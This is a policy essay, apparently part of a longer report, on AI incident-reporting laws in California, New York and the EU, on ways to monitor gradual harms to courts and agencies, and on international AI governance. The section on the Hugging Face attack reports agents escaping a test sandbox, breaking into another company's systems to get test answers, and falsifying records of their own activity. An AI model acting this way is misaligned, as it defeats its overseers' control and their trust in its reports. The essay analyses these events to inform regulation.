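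The thresholds for sudden dangers are less clear than this suggests. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for AI research if it is as useful as giving every researcher at the company "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". Two honest managers could easily disagree about whether a model meets that standard. Anthropic admitted in February 2026 that ruling out one of its own thresholds for AI research required judgments "more subjective than we would like". Both companies kept these thresholds because they consider the danger serious enough to justify an imperfect test. OpenAI's promise about model behaviour follows the same reasoning.

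Persuasion is easier to measure than either of those. A company could, for instance, set its threshold at the point where a model changes opinions more than professional canvassers do in a controlled experiment. The chatbots in the UK contest had already passed that point. Deciding how to respond is harder. A developer can train a model to refuse questions about growing a pathogen and lose little of value. But the persuasive chatbots worked mainly by offering many factual claims, and a model that refused to do that would be useless to a student or a journalist. The companies' claim that persuasion can't have a threshold is therefore weak, though they have better reason to doubt that holding back a model is the right response.

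Companies could attach a milder requirement to the threshold. If a model passed it, the company might have to forbid customers from giving a chatbot hidden political instructions, or let outside researchers check whether the model is as persuasive in daily life as in the laboratory.

The companies are right that no test before release would help with the flood of public comments, but a threshold can also apply after release. A company could promise to warn an agency whenever the number of comments its users draft to that agency passes ten times the usual level. If users normally draft 100 a month, for example, a rise to 4,000 would trigger a warning. The company could count the comments with the kind of automated system that already lets it study conversations without staff reading them. It shouldn't block the comments, because a surge might only mean that many people are angry about a proposal,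 but the agency would have some warning before its backlog grew. The count would not include comments written with other companies' models or with models that people run on their own computers.

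## Incident reports and monitoring

Tests before release can only indicate what a model might do, so laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU also require developers to report some incidents, as airlines and drug makers have had to do for decades. Incident reporting suits sudden harm because there is a specific event to report, with a date and a probable cause, and someone usually notices it.

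California's SB 53, in the text that AGORA reproduces, requires a short report that gives the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. A developer could write this in half an hour for the earlier example of a nerve agent in a railway station.

An advocacy group's 20,000 AI-drafted letters to an air quality board would be much harder to report. They would arrive over several weeks. The AI developer wouldn't know where its customers had sent them, and the board couldn't tell whether they had changed its decision, so nobody would have both the facts and a reason to report them.

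### What counts as an incident

SB 53 makes developers report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters), and a person dies or is hurt as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, turns into actual harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this kills or injures someone.
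4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) write in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition. They object that three of the four kinds of incident require someone to have already been harmed, and a government is unlikely to need a report to learn that 50 people have died.

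The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents". LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that legislators wrote the definition for finished AI products and never adapted it to models. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A single death qualifies, even if the model contributed to it only indirectly. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* adds serious cybersecurity breaches and specifies that harm to health includes mental health.

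| What happens | California, New York and Illinois | EU companies' deadline under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| A model contributes to one death | Reportable only if the cause was a loss of control or access to the weights | 10 days |
| Someone steals a model's weights and nobody is hurt | Not reportable | 5 days, if the breach is serious |
| A model's cyberattack does $10 million of damage | Probably not reportable | 5 days, if the breach is serious |
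| A model causes serious, irreversible disruption to a power grid | Reportable only if people are hurt or the damage is catastrophic | 2 days |
| A model deceives its developer | Reportable only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | None, unless it leads to another listed harm |
| A model's involvement leads to a breach of fundamental-rights law | Not reportable | 15 days |

The provision in the last row is the one in these laws most likely to cover gradual harm. The Dutch benefits scandal shows how it might apply. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for using childcare benefit applicants' nationality in ways that were discriminatory and broke EU data protection law. If a tax office did the same today with a frontier model, the model's developer would arguably have to report it.

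The 15-day reporting period starts only when the developer learns that its model was involved. The Dutch tax office had used the nationality data for years before the data protection authority ruled against it, and a developer in California might have learned of it only from news reports. The category also requires a breach of a legal duty. EU law contains no specific duty to keep a public comment process informative, so an agency could lose track of public opinion without anyone breaching a legal duty.

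The AI Act has a parallel reporting duty for providers of high-risk systems, such as systems that decide benefit claims. These providers would know more than the model's developer about what the system does. The duty will have little effect until the high-risk rules apply in December 2027.

### Deadlines, recipients and secrecy

A developer in California must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York will allow 72 hours for an ordinary report. Members of the public can also send reports to the California office, but it is only required to review those from developers.

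The EU's reports go to the AI Office and, where relevant, to national authorities, and they contain far more than California's. In their first report, companies that sign the Code describe the harm, the people affected, the chain of events and their own response. They update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and send a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving it.

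SB 53 has no such follow-up. A developer may amend its first report but doesn't have to, and LawAI finds nothing in the act that lets the emergency office order a technical investigation. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) similarly criticizes all three state laws for not specifying what investigation should follow a report or what evidence the developer must keep.

The public sees very little of California's incident reports. The state can pass them to other state agencies or the federal government, but they are exempt from public records requests. The first annual summary, with only combined and anonymous information, is due from 1 January 2027. Few companies train frontier models and few events meet the definition, so the first summary could be almost empty. Readers wouldn't know whether nothing had gone wrong, nobody had noticed, or company lawyers had decided that the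 events didn't qualify.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because companies will write less candid reports if every sentence may appear in a lawsuit. Aviation has a better compromise, a confidential NASA system through which American pilots and other aviation staff have reported mistakes and close calls since 1976. NASA removes the identifying details, then publishes many of the individual accounts so others can learn how each mistake happened. California's annual totals won't show how individual incidents happened. The EU's Code doesn't require the AI Office to publish incident reports, though it states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

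### The attack on Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well agents built on two of its models could hack. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards and confined the agents to an environment without internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the test answers. LawAI reports that roughly 1,200 agents were involved, of which 700 took part in the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its agents were responsible.

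This attack was sudden, well documented and alarming, but it was not an easy case for a law about critical safety incidents. Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so it could qualify only as the fourth kind of incident, deception. In July, Arnold and Llerena couldn't tell whether the agents had hidden what they were doing. It later emerged that some had falsified the records of their own activity, which makes the case for deception much stronger. The attack also happened during a test of hacking ability, not a test designed to provoke deception. The last condition, that the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, is the difficult one. A developer would have to judge this before reporting, but regulators need the report to judge it themselves.

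LawAI says it is unclear from public data whether the internal model was trained with enough computation for SB 53 to cover it.

Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state decided the attack did not meet the reporting threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, and that none of these triggered the law either. The law's requirement of death or injury therefore excludes some dramatic events as well as slow ones.

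The EU did better, partly by luck. OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office, but the Act's wording might not have required a report, because "property" in the definition seems to mean physical objects. The duty to report it comes from the Commission's guidelines and the Code, neither of which is legally binding. OpenAI did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded a registry of software packages, and it hasn't said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

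A rule about near misses might have helped more than either law. Domino and Weedon write that a team at OpenAI had seen an agent from the experiment on the internet in May, about two months before the public heard of the attack. The Code defines a near miss as a serious incident that could have happened but didn't, but LawAI says it's unclear whether companies have to report a near miss on its own.

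California eventually got its information through an investigation by its attorney general, Rob Bonta. He opened it in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI for details about its models' security and risks, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He sued in November. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state called the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accused the company of misleading the public about its products' safety. A subpoena can produce much more than SB 53's short report, but only after somebody has told the attorney general that there is something to investigate, which the two companies had already done in this case by making the incident public.

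Proposals for reform followed quickly. OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models still in training or testing. Governor Newsom ordered officials to recommend a wider definition of critical safety incidents. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) describes a bill in Congress that would also require incident reports. LawAI wants developers to report stolen weights, escapes from controls and autonomous cyberattacks even if nobody is harmed, and wants the state to have powers to investigate.

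These changes would fix most of what went wrong in July, but they would do little for courts or elections. LawAI's broadest proposal would make developers report anything they consider important to public safety, public health or national security. A developer that noticed its model misleading voters could reasonably conclude that this mattered to none of the three. The case for wider reporting still applies to gradual harms like this one. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy, and evidence about gradual harm is scarcer than evidence about cyberattacks.

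### A slow rise in false citations

Invented citations in court filings are a good test of the same rules, because judges can identify each one with certainty. Suppose the number in one country rises over two years from 20 a month to 400, and each costs the court and the opposing side $3,000 in wasted time. At 400 a month, the losses would be $14.4 million a year and would take almost 70 years to reach California's $1 billion threshold. Even then, the harm would fail the single-incident and conduct tests in all three states, like the wrongful benefit denials in the earlier example.

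The EU's fundamental-rights category might cover the worst cases. Someone who lost a case because the judge relied on an invented precedent could argue that the court had denied them a fair hearing, which EU law guarantees in cases where it applies. But usually the other side or the judge catches the mistake, and the lawyer pays a fine. The Code lets a company combine similar incidents in one report, but only if each is serious on its own. Companies must also report patterns they notice, including data on near misses, if these are connected to a serious incident. That requirement would not cover four hundred minor errors a month if none of them was connected to a serious incident.

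Companies may also not hear about incidents involving their models. A judge who finds an invented case in a lawyer's filing has no reason to contact the company whose model produced it, and the lawyer may not say which model that was. The Code partly addresses this by directing companies to look for incidents in media reports, research papers and incident databases.

### What incident databases can show

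The best-known public collection is the AI Incident Database, which has recorded well over 1,000 incidents. Anyone can submit a news story or other report. Editors decide whether it meets the database's definition of harm or near harm, and group reports about the same event. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor uses software to find incidents in news articles from around the world. Damien Charlotin's database of invented citations, described earlier, covers a single problem and relies on court decisions, so its entries are easier to confirm.

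Such collections are good at showing that a kind of harm exists and how it happens. A court clerk who reads a few dozen of Charlotin's cases will know what to look for. The collections are much worse at showing how common a harm is or whether it's increasing. Stanford's AI Index, an annual review of the field, counted 233 incidents for 2024 in the AI Incident Database, 56 percent more than the year before. The increase may reflect more harm, but more people were also using AI and more journalists were writing about it. Reporters may also ignore invented citations once they stop being news, even as the number grows.

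A doubling in the count is even compatible with an improvement. The following figures are invented.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| False citations recorded | 500 | 1,000 |
| Share that judges catch | 50% | 100% |
| Actual false citations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Filings written with AI | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| False citations per 100 AI-assisted filings | 2 | 0.5 |

The recorded number doubles because judges check more carefully. The burden on the courts stays the same, and AI-assisted filings become four times as reliable. The database contains only the first row, so nobody could discover this from it.

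Incident databases have a deeper problem with gradual harm because each entry describes an event. An entry can cover a family that a tax office wrongly accused of fraud, but not the declining value of public comments, unless a journalist happens to write about a particular comment campaign.

### Ways to watch for gradual harm

A gradual harm may have no single event to report, so somebody has to measure the same thing repeatedly to detect it. California began to do this for jobs in May 2026, when Governor Newsom ordered the state's employment department to launch a public dashboard within 90 days that uses unemployment insurance data to show AI's effects on different industries, according to Weintraub's *Governor Newsom Signs Executive Order Requiring New Oversight on AI’s Impact* (2026). Claims for unemployment benefits come mostly from people who lost a job, so they would miss graduates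 whom employers never hired. The payroll records that employers file for the same insurance scheme could show that hiring had slowed, but not whether AI was the cause.

Developers could regularly publish usage data showing how many conversations involve court filings, benefit decisions or letters to public agencies. This would supply the number of AI-assisted filings, which the citation database lacks, and could show a surge in letters before the agencies complained. It wouldn't show whether the letters did any harm, and it would miss privately run models. A count for one small town might identify someone, but the privacy risk is low if companies publish only large totals. Companies may object that a breakdown by industry tells competitors who their customers are, but broad categories would largely avoid this. OpenAI and Anthropic have published occasional studies of this kind. There is also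 a precedent for making usage figures compulsory, since the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish their user numbers every six months.

**Access for researchers.** Outside researchers could ask questions that a company would rather not ask, and check how it classifies conversations. The risk to privacy is much greater, because people tell chatbots about their health, marriages and legal troubles. Statistical agencies handle similar risks with tax records by letting approved researchers analyse them in a secure facility and take away only the results. Researchers can also ask for volunteers. The WildChat project collected a million conversations by giving people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to keep their chats. People who accept such an offer may not be typical users.

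Access to data doesn't help much if the data are wrong. In 2021 Facebook admitted that a dataset it had given to researchers left out about half of its American users, those without clear political leanings. An Italian academic had noticed that the figures didn't match another Facebook report. Researchers therefore need a way to check a company's data against an independent source.

**Decision records.** For each decision, an agency could record whether AI contributed, which model version it used, who checked the result, and the reason for the outcome. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend such records. In the example of the benefits office that wrongly refused 200,000 people, an auditor might see that successful appeals had tripled after a software update, years before the losses reached $1.2 billion. The records would contain sensitive personal information, but the agency could keep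 them confidential and publish only the rates of refusal and successful appeal. If a supplier considers its model version a trade secret, the government can make disclosure a condition of the contract.

Governments have mostly tried something simpler, a public list of the tools they use. In February 2024 Britain said that such a register would be mandatory for central departments. That November the *Guardian* found that no department had added a tool since the announcement. Departments have now published dozens of entries, but a list of tools can't show how many people each tool refused. A requirement to record individual decisions would probably need someone to check that agencies complied.

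Researchers could run panel surveys, which would ask the same people every year whether they trust their local court, can reach a human official, or still write to their representatives. This makes small changes much easier to detect. Suppose trust in a court falls from 60 to 57 percent in a survey of 1,500 people. With a new sample each year, chance could easily produce a difference of up to 3.5 points, so the fall might not be real. If the same 1,500 people answer both times and their answers are fairly stable (a correlation of 0.7), chance would rarely produce a difference above 2 points.

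A panel survey needs nothing from companies, and its participants have all consented. Its main drawbacks are expense and the gradual loss of participants. It also can't easily separate AI's effect on trust in a court from other influences without the comparison of early and late adopters suggested earlier. Pew already asks members of its American panel about chatbots, and Britain's Understanding Society study has followed the same households for years, but neither was designed to track AI's effects on institutions. A panel of judges and caseworkers might be more useful than one of voters because its members could report how long they spend on each filing and how often they can't tell what the sender wants.

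**Stress tests.** Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also recommend simulating risks to institutions before they appear. Bank regulators have done something similar since the financial crisis by calculating whether each bank would survive a hypothetical recession. An agency could ask 900 volunteers what they think of an imaginary proposal and have them write comments on it. It would then add 8,100 AI-written comments from a simulated campaign, give all the comments to its staff and software, and compare their summary with the volunteers' actual views. This would directly measure whether the agency can still learn what people want, which none of the other methods does. It also requires no access to private conversations or company secrets.

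In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early language model to submit 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of the comments on the federal website, and people who tried to tell them from human ones did no better than chance. Weiss then told the government what he had done, and it removed the comments. Election officials in Arizona have rehearsed their response to deepfakes, including fake recordings of their own colleagues.

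A simulation can miss the effect of discouragement, because the volunteers will write their 900 comments whatever the agency does, while real residents may give up after a filter rejects them once. Publishing the full results would also show the next campaign which messages got through. The agency could instead give the details to an auditor and publish only how closely the summary matched the volunteers' views, then repeat the exercise each time it changed its software.

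## How governments and international bodies divide their attention

Any agency could run such an exercise, but it would need money and a reason to do it, and both usually come from governments. In their cooperation on AI and the bodies they set up to test it, governments have mostly concentrated on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, or on economic growth. The main exception is a Council of Europe treaty on AI, human rights and democracy, known as the Framework Convention, which is not yet in force.

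### A treaty about democracy

The Framework Convention on AI is the first binding international treaty on the subject (Council of Europe, 2024). It was opened for signature by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union. Countries that join must adopt or maintain measures that seek to stop people using AI to undermine the "integrity, independence and effectiveness of democratic institutions and processes". They must also try to protect people's fair access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely.

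The treaty's scope does not depend on how many people die, whether the harm comes from a single incident or how advanced the model is. The vote-suppressing robocalls, the 20,000 letters and the 200,000 wrongful benefit refusals all fall within its subject matter, though they fell outside California's definition of catastrophic risk.

Some other duties are more concrete. If an AI system could significantly affect human rights, the state must make sure that someone documents the system and its use, and that people can learn enough to contest a decision and can complain to an authority. The state must also have independent oversight and consider whether to ban uses incompatible with democracy. These duties would help a person refused by the benefits office a lot, but they would help an air quality board with a full inbox much less, because nobody has used AI to make a decision about the board.

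The treaty's wording is also weak. A country may "maintain" existing measures instead of adopting new ones, so a government could argue that its current election law is enough. The treaty has no court of its own, and countries that disagree about its meaning have to negotiate.

### How to assess harm to an institution

The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) offers a way to do the risk assessments that the treaty requires. Countries may use it or another method. It has four parts: an analysis of the system and its setting, consultation with the people it could affect, a detailed assessment, and a plan to reduce the harm.

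The benefits office could use it before buying its model. Staff would first ask whether they need AI at all, or whether the existing process does the job better. They would then rate each possible harm on four things:

- **Scale:** how serious a wrongful refusal is for one claimant. A loss of $6,000 could mean an eviction.
- **Scope:** how many people it could affect and for how long. In this example it is very wide, at 200,000 people over six years.
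- **Reversibility:** whether the office could put people back where they were. It can repay the money, but probably can't return the flat.
- **Probability:** how likely the refusals are, judging from tests and from other offices' experience.

The method has no set formula for combining the ratings. Its suggested focus for democracy and the rule of law is wide and long-lasting effects on institutions and society, so a harm that is small for each person can still count as large overall.

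The method also includes a question, missing from the EU's fundamental rights assessments, about what happens when a system operates alongside others that do similar work. But the team answering it at one agency may know little about other agencies' systems, and neither the method nor the treaty requires anyone to read all the assessments together.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues place the convention among the frameworks that mainly address harms to individuals and particular uses. This slightly understates its article on democratic institutions, but it is accurate about the convention's tools. An assessment starts from an AI system that an organisation plans to build or use. A board that receives AI-written letters through ordinary email has no such system to assess.

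### Exemptions and missing ratifications

The treaty applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each country chooses between applying the treaty's principles and taking "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. The EU declared it will apply the principles through its AI Act, so delays to that law, including the postponement of most high-risk rules to December 2027, also delay the treaty's application in the EU.

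CAIDP, a campaign group on AI policy, was disappointed that the treaty did not fully cover private companies, whose systems it thinks have the greatest impact. The treaty excludes national defence, and countries don't have to apply it to national security activities, although these must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The national security exemption is a large gap in a treaty about democracy, since governments that want to monitor their critics often cite national security. Research on unreleased systems is also exempt, unless the testing could interfere with rights or democracy.

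The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories as of late October 2026 but only one ratification, from the EU, which is not a member. If the remaining four ratifications all came on 15 December 2026, the treaty would take effect on 1 April 2027, and the first countries' reports on what they had done would be due by spring 2029.

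Fifteen members have signed, so three ratifications seem realistic. Switzerland is preparing to implement the treaty and plans to review where its authorities use AI and the risks involved, according to Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026). The United States signed under President Biden but is unlikely to ratify soon. Kornbluh reports that President Trump said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" AI.

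In June 2026 a committee of the Council's Parliamentary Assembly proposed a resolution urging countries to ratify. *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence* (Bergamini, 2026) describes mostly gradual harms, such as fabricated news, biased policy advice, declining trust and the concentration of power in a few companies. Bergamini calls rule by a conscious "super AI" a hypothesis and wants governments to watch the damage today's AI is already doing. Yet in the draft resolution the committee also asks them to consider a moratorium on developing such an AI, so politicians who care mainly about democracy evidently don't feel they have to choose between addressing gradual harms and catastrophic risks.

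### What the international scientists cover

Governments at the first AI summit, in 2023, commissioned a regular scientific review of advanced AI. The second edition, the International AI Safety Report 2026, came out in February of that year. More than 100 experts worked on it, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report sorts the risks into three groups.

| Group | Risks with their own section |
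|---|---|
| Malicious use | Criminal use of AI-generated content; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons |
| Malfunctions | Unreliable systems; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Effects on jobs; risks to human autonomy |

Two of the eight sections, on manipulation and autonomy, directly concern people's ability to think and choose for themselves. But manipulation appears under malicious use, which implies a culprit, and the section on autonomy is mostly about individuals. None of the eight is about courts, public agencies or the press. Institutions appear mainly in a later section on resilience, as part of society's defence against AI incidents.

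The first edition, in January 2025, was broader, with separate sections on bias, privacy, market concentration, the environment and copyright. The second concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new United Nations panel. This division of labour is sensible if the panel covers the topics that the second edition dropped.

The report acknowledges that its evidence is weak. It found that AI-written content can change beliefs as effectively as human writing in experiments, but that real-world manipulation was documented but not widespread. The eight-week study of hidden persuasion has since supported this caution. On autonomy, the report had only early evidence that relying on AI weakens critical thinking and makes people accept AI answers too readily.

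A Polish study of colonoscopies is among the best evidence that relying on AI can weaken people's skills. After doctors had got used to AI assistance, they found precancerous growths in 22 percent of the colonoscopies they did without it, down from 28 percent before AI was introduced. Other changes at the clinics may have contributed to the drop. Hartzog and Silbey fear this kind of loss in institutions generally.

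The evidence on loss of control was also limited. In February the experts judged that AI systems could not yet cause it on a dangerous scale, although the relevant abilities were improving. They described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may choose useless measures, while those that wait may act too late. The dilemma applies at least as well to a court system that is slowly losing expertise, because no clear event will mark the point at which it is too late to act. After the summer's attack on Hugging Face, governments had much better evidence about escaping agents, but no comparable event improved the evidence about institutions.

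### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The first summit took place at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Read's *Annex A*, written for the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, describes the summit's focus on catastrophic risk from frontier AI and the objection that this distracted from harms already under way. The 28 participating countries, including China and the United States, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", though they also mentioned bias and privacy. In London that week, US Vice President Kamala Harris argued for a wider view, asking whether it is not existential for an elderly man to lose his health plan because of a faulty algorithm.

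The emphasis then changed at almost every meeting.

| Summit | Main emphasis | What came out of it |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Catastrophic risk from frontier models | A joint declaration and the scientific review |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks for severe risks |
| Paris, February 2025 | Investment, access and sustainability | A statement that the US and UK refused to sign |
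| New Delhi, February 2026 | Development and wider access to AI | A voluntary declaration, and company promises on usage data and tests in more languages |

In Paris, US vice president JD Vance objected to too much caution about AI, telling the audience that he had come to talk about its opportunities, not its safety. The British government objected partly to too little caution. It complained that the summit's statement was too vague about global governance and didn't deal properly with national security.

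As attention moved away from catastrophic risk, most of it went to growth and access rather than democracy. The Paris and New Delhi meetings did discuss jobs, languages and inclusion, which matter to the social contract. A country that can't build or adapt its own models will probably end up with models in its public offices that reflect another country's values. But neither meeting produced a commitment to measure how AI affects elections or courts. The closest was a promise by companies in New Delhi to share anonymous, combined data on how people use AI. Its stated purpose was to inform policy on jobs and skills, but the same data could show a surge in AI-written letters to public agencies.

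Catastrophic risk may return to the agenda at the next summit, which Switzerland will host in Geneva in June 2027. Schurter (2026), in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*, reports that members of parliament from every political group want the summit to focus on global AI risks. Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) describes a motion that would instruct the government to use the summit to start work on a binding agreement about severe risks. The government shares part of the concern but for now opposes the motion, even as it prepares to join a treaty on democracy.

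### Two institutes with new names

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes around the Bletchley summit, and both later took "safety" out of the name.

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse, and would not deal with freedom of speech. Its work changed less than the new name suggests. Its researchers helped to run the 77,000-person experiment on political persuasion described earlier, which did not require the government to rule on which opinions people may express. In a December 2025 report, the institute published a survey in which about a third of British adults said they had used AI for emotional support or company during the previous year.

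The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He wanted the center to study "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The next month, the White House's AI plan called for removing references to misinformation from the government's voluntary guide to managing AI risk.

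But the center continued to study political content. In September 2025 it reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models did. This is reasonable to test, and it resembles the worry about foreign values in public software. The test would be more useful to voters if the center also applied it to the political slant of American models on American subjects, although a government that grades its critics' opinions would create a different problem.

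By October 2026, the center had taken its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Morales (2026), in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, reports that the president thought AI had a branding problem.

The center's staffing has been less stable than its work requires. A director resigned in July after three months, according to TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites an October report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to two officials whom Lutnick had invited to help manage the center. Kornbluh puts the budget at about $10 million a year, compared with $2.1 billion for federal oversight of drugs, and describes the center's new testing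 regime as secret and voluntary. With so little money, the center would probably have to put weapons and cyberattacks first, even if its staff wanted to study courts and elections.

### China's wider list of harms

China's rules cover more kinds of social harm than any American frontier law. The government's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, forbid discrimination, false information, and content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. Services must uphold "core socialist values". A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm.

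Officials turned these principles into tests in a 2024 technical standard. It lists 31 risks, ranging from subversion to age discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. A company needs at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of them. The company needs another 500 that the model should normally answer, including some on China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent. The chatbot therefore has to discuss politics acceptably rather than avoid the subject. A national standard with similar tests replaced this one in November 2025.

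In a democracy, 20,000 AI-written letters are a problem because officials can't tell what residents want. A Chinese regulator has reason to scrutinise a service that helps 20,000 residents complain about the same factory because it can mobilise people. "Social harm" can mean a threat to the state's authority, and a rule against it may weaken the participation that a democratic rule would protect. A law's breadth alone is therefore a poor measure of how well it protects institutions, because it also matters whom those institutions answer to.

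Some of the Chinese rules would help citizens in any country. Since September 2025, providers and platforms have had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video. In December 2025, the internet regulator proposed rules for humanlike chatbots that would require companies to watch for emotional dependence and remind users to take a break after two hours.

Chinese officials have also paid more attention to catastrophic risks. The second version of the government-backed AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, covers loss of control and help with weapons alongside lost jobs and dependence on chatbots. In November 2026, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that leading models were already showing signs of slipping out of human control, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten humanity's survival.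 Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, considered this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

The essay has no legal force and the framework is only guidance, while China's binding rules still concentrate on content and public-facing services. But the essay makes it harder to argue that China would never discuss limits on dangerous AI. It also gives China and the United States a possible subject for agreement, though they are much less likely to agree on the role AI should play in elections.

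### The United Nations and what the public can see

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue between governments. The panel reviews research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI, and the dialogue's topics include human rights and social effects. The panel's scope is broad enough to include gradual harm to institutions, if the experts choose to cover it. The United States voted against the panel's membership in February 2026, and an American official at the New Delhi summit that month rejected global governance of AI outright. The panel can still publish its findings, but it can't require American companies to provide data.

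These bodies differ a great deal in whether they produce information or only state principles.

| Instrument | Binding? | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Yes, once in force | Information for people affected by some decisions; countries' progress reports, with no duty to publish them |
| HUDERIA method | No | Encouragement to publish assessments |
| International AI Safety Report and UN panel | No | Reviews of existing research |
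| Summit declarations | No | Mostly principles; companies' safety frameworks after Seoul |
| British and American institutes | No, testing is voluntary | Whichever results the institutes publish |
| China's measures and standards | The measures are | Labels on AI content and lists of registered services, but not the full security assessments |

The instruments with the broadest scope provide the least information about how AI is used. The treaty covers every public authority in the countries that join, but residents may learn nothing from it about an agency's use of AI until the agency makes a decision about them. Switzerland's survey of its own authorities could be more informative if the government publishes it and counts decisions made with AI as well as AI tools. The Council of Europe's *Generative AI and democracy* (2026) concludes that safe technology is not enough to protect democracy,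 because the effects depend on the organisations and rules around it. Governments that accept this will have to collect information from courts, agencies and newsrooms, which are mostly outside the reach of an institute that tests models.
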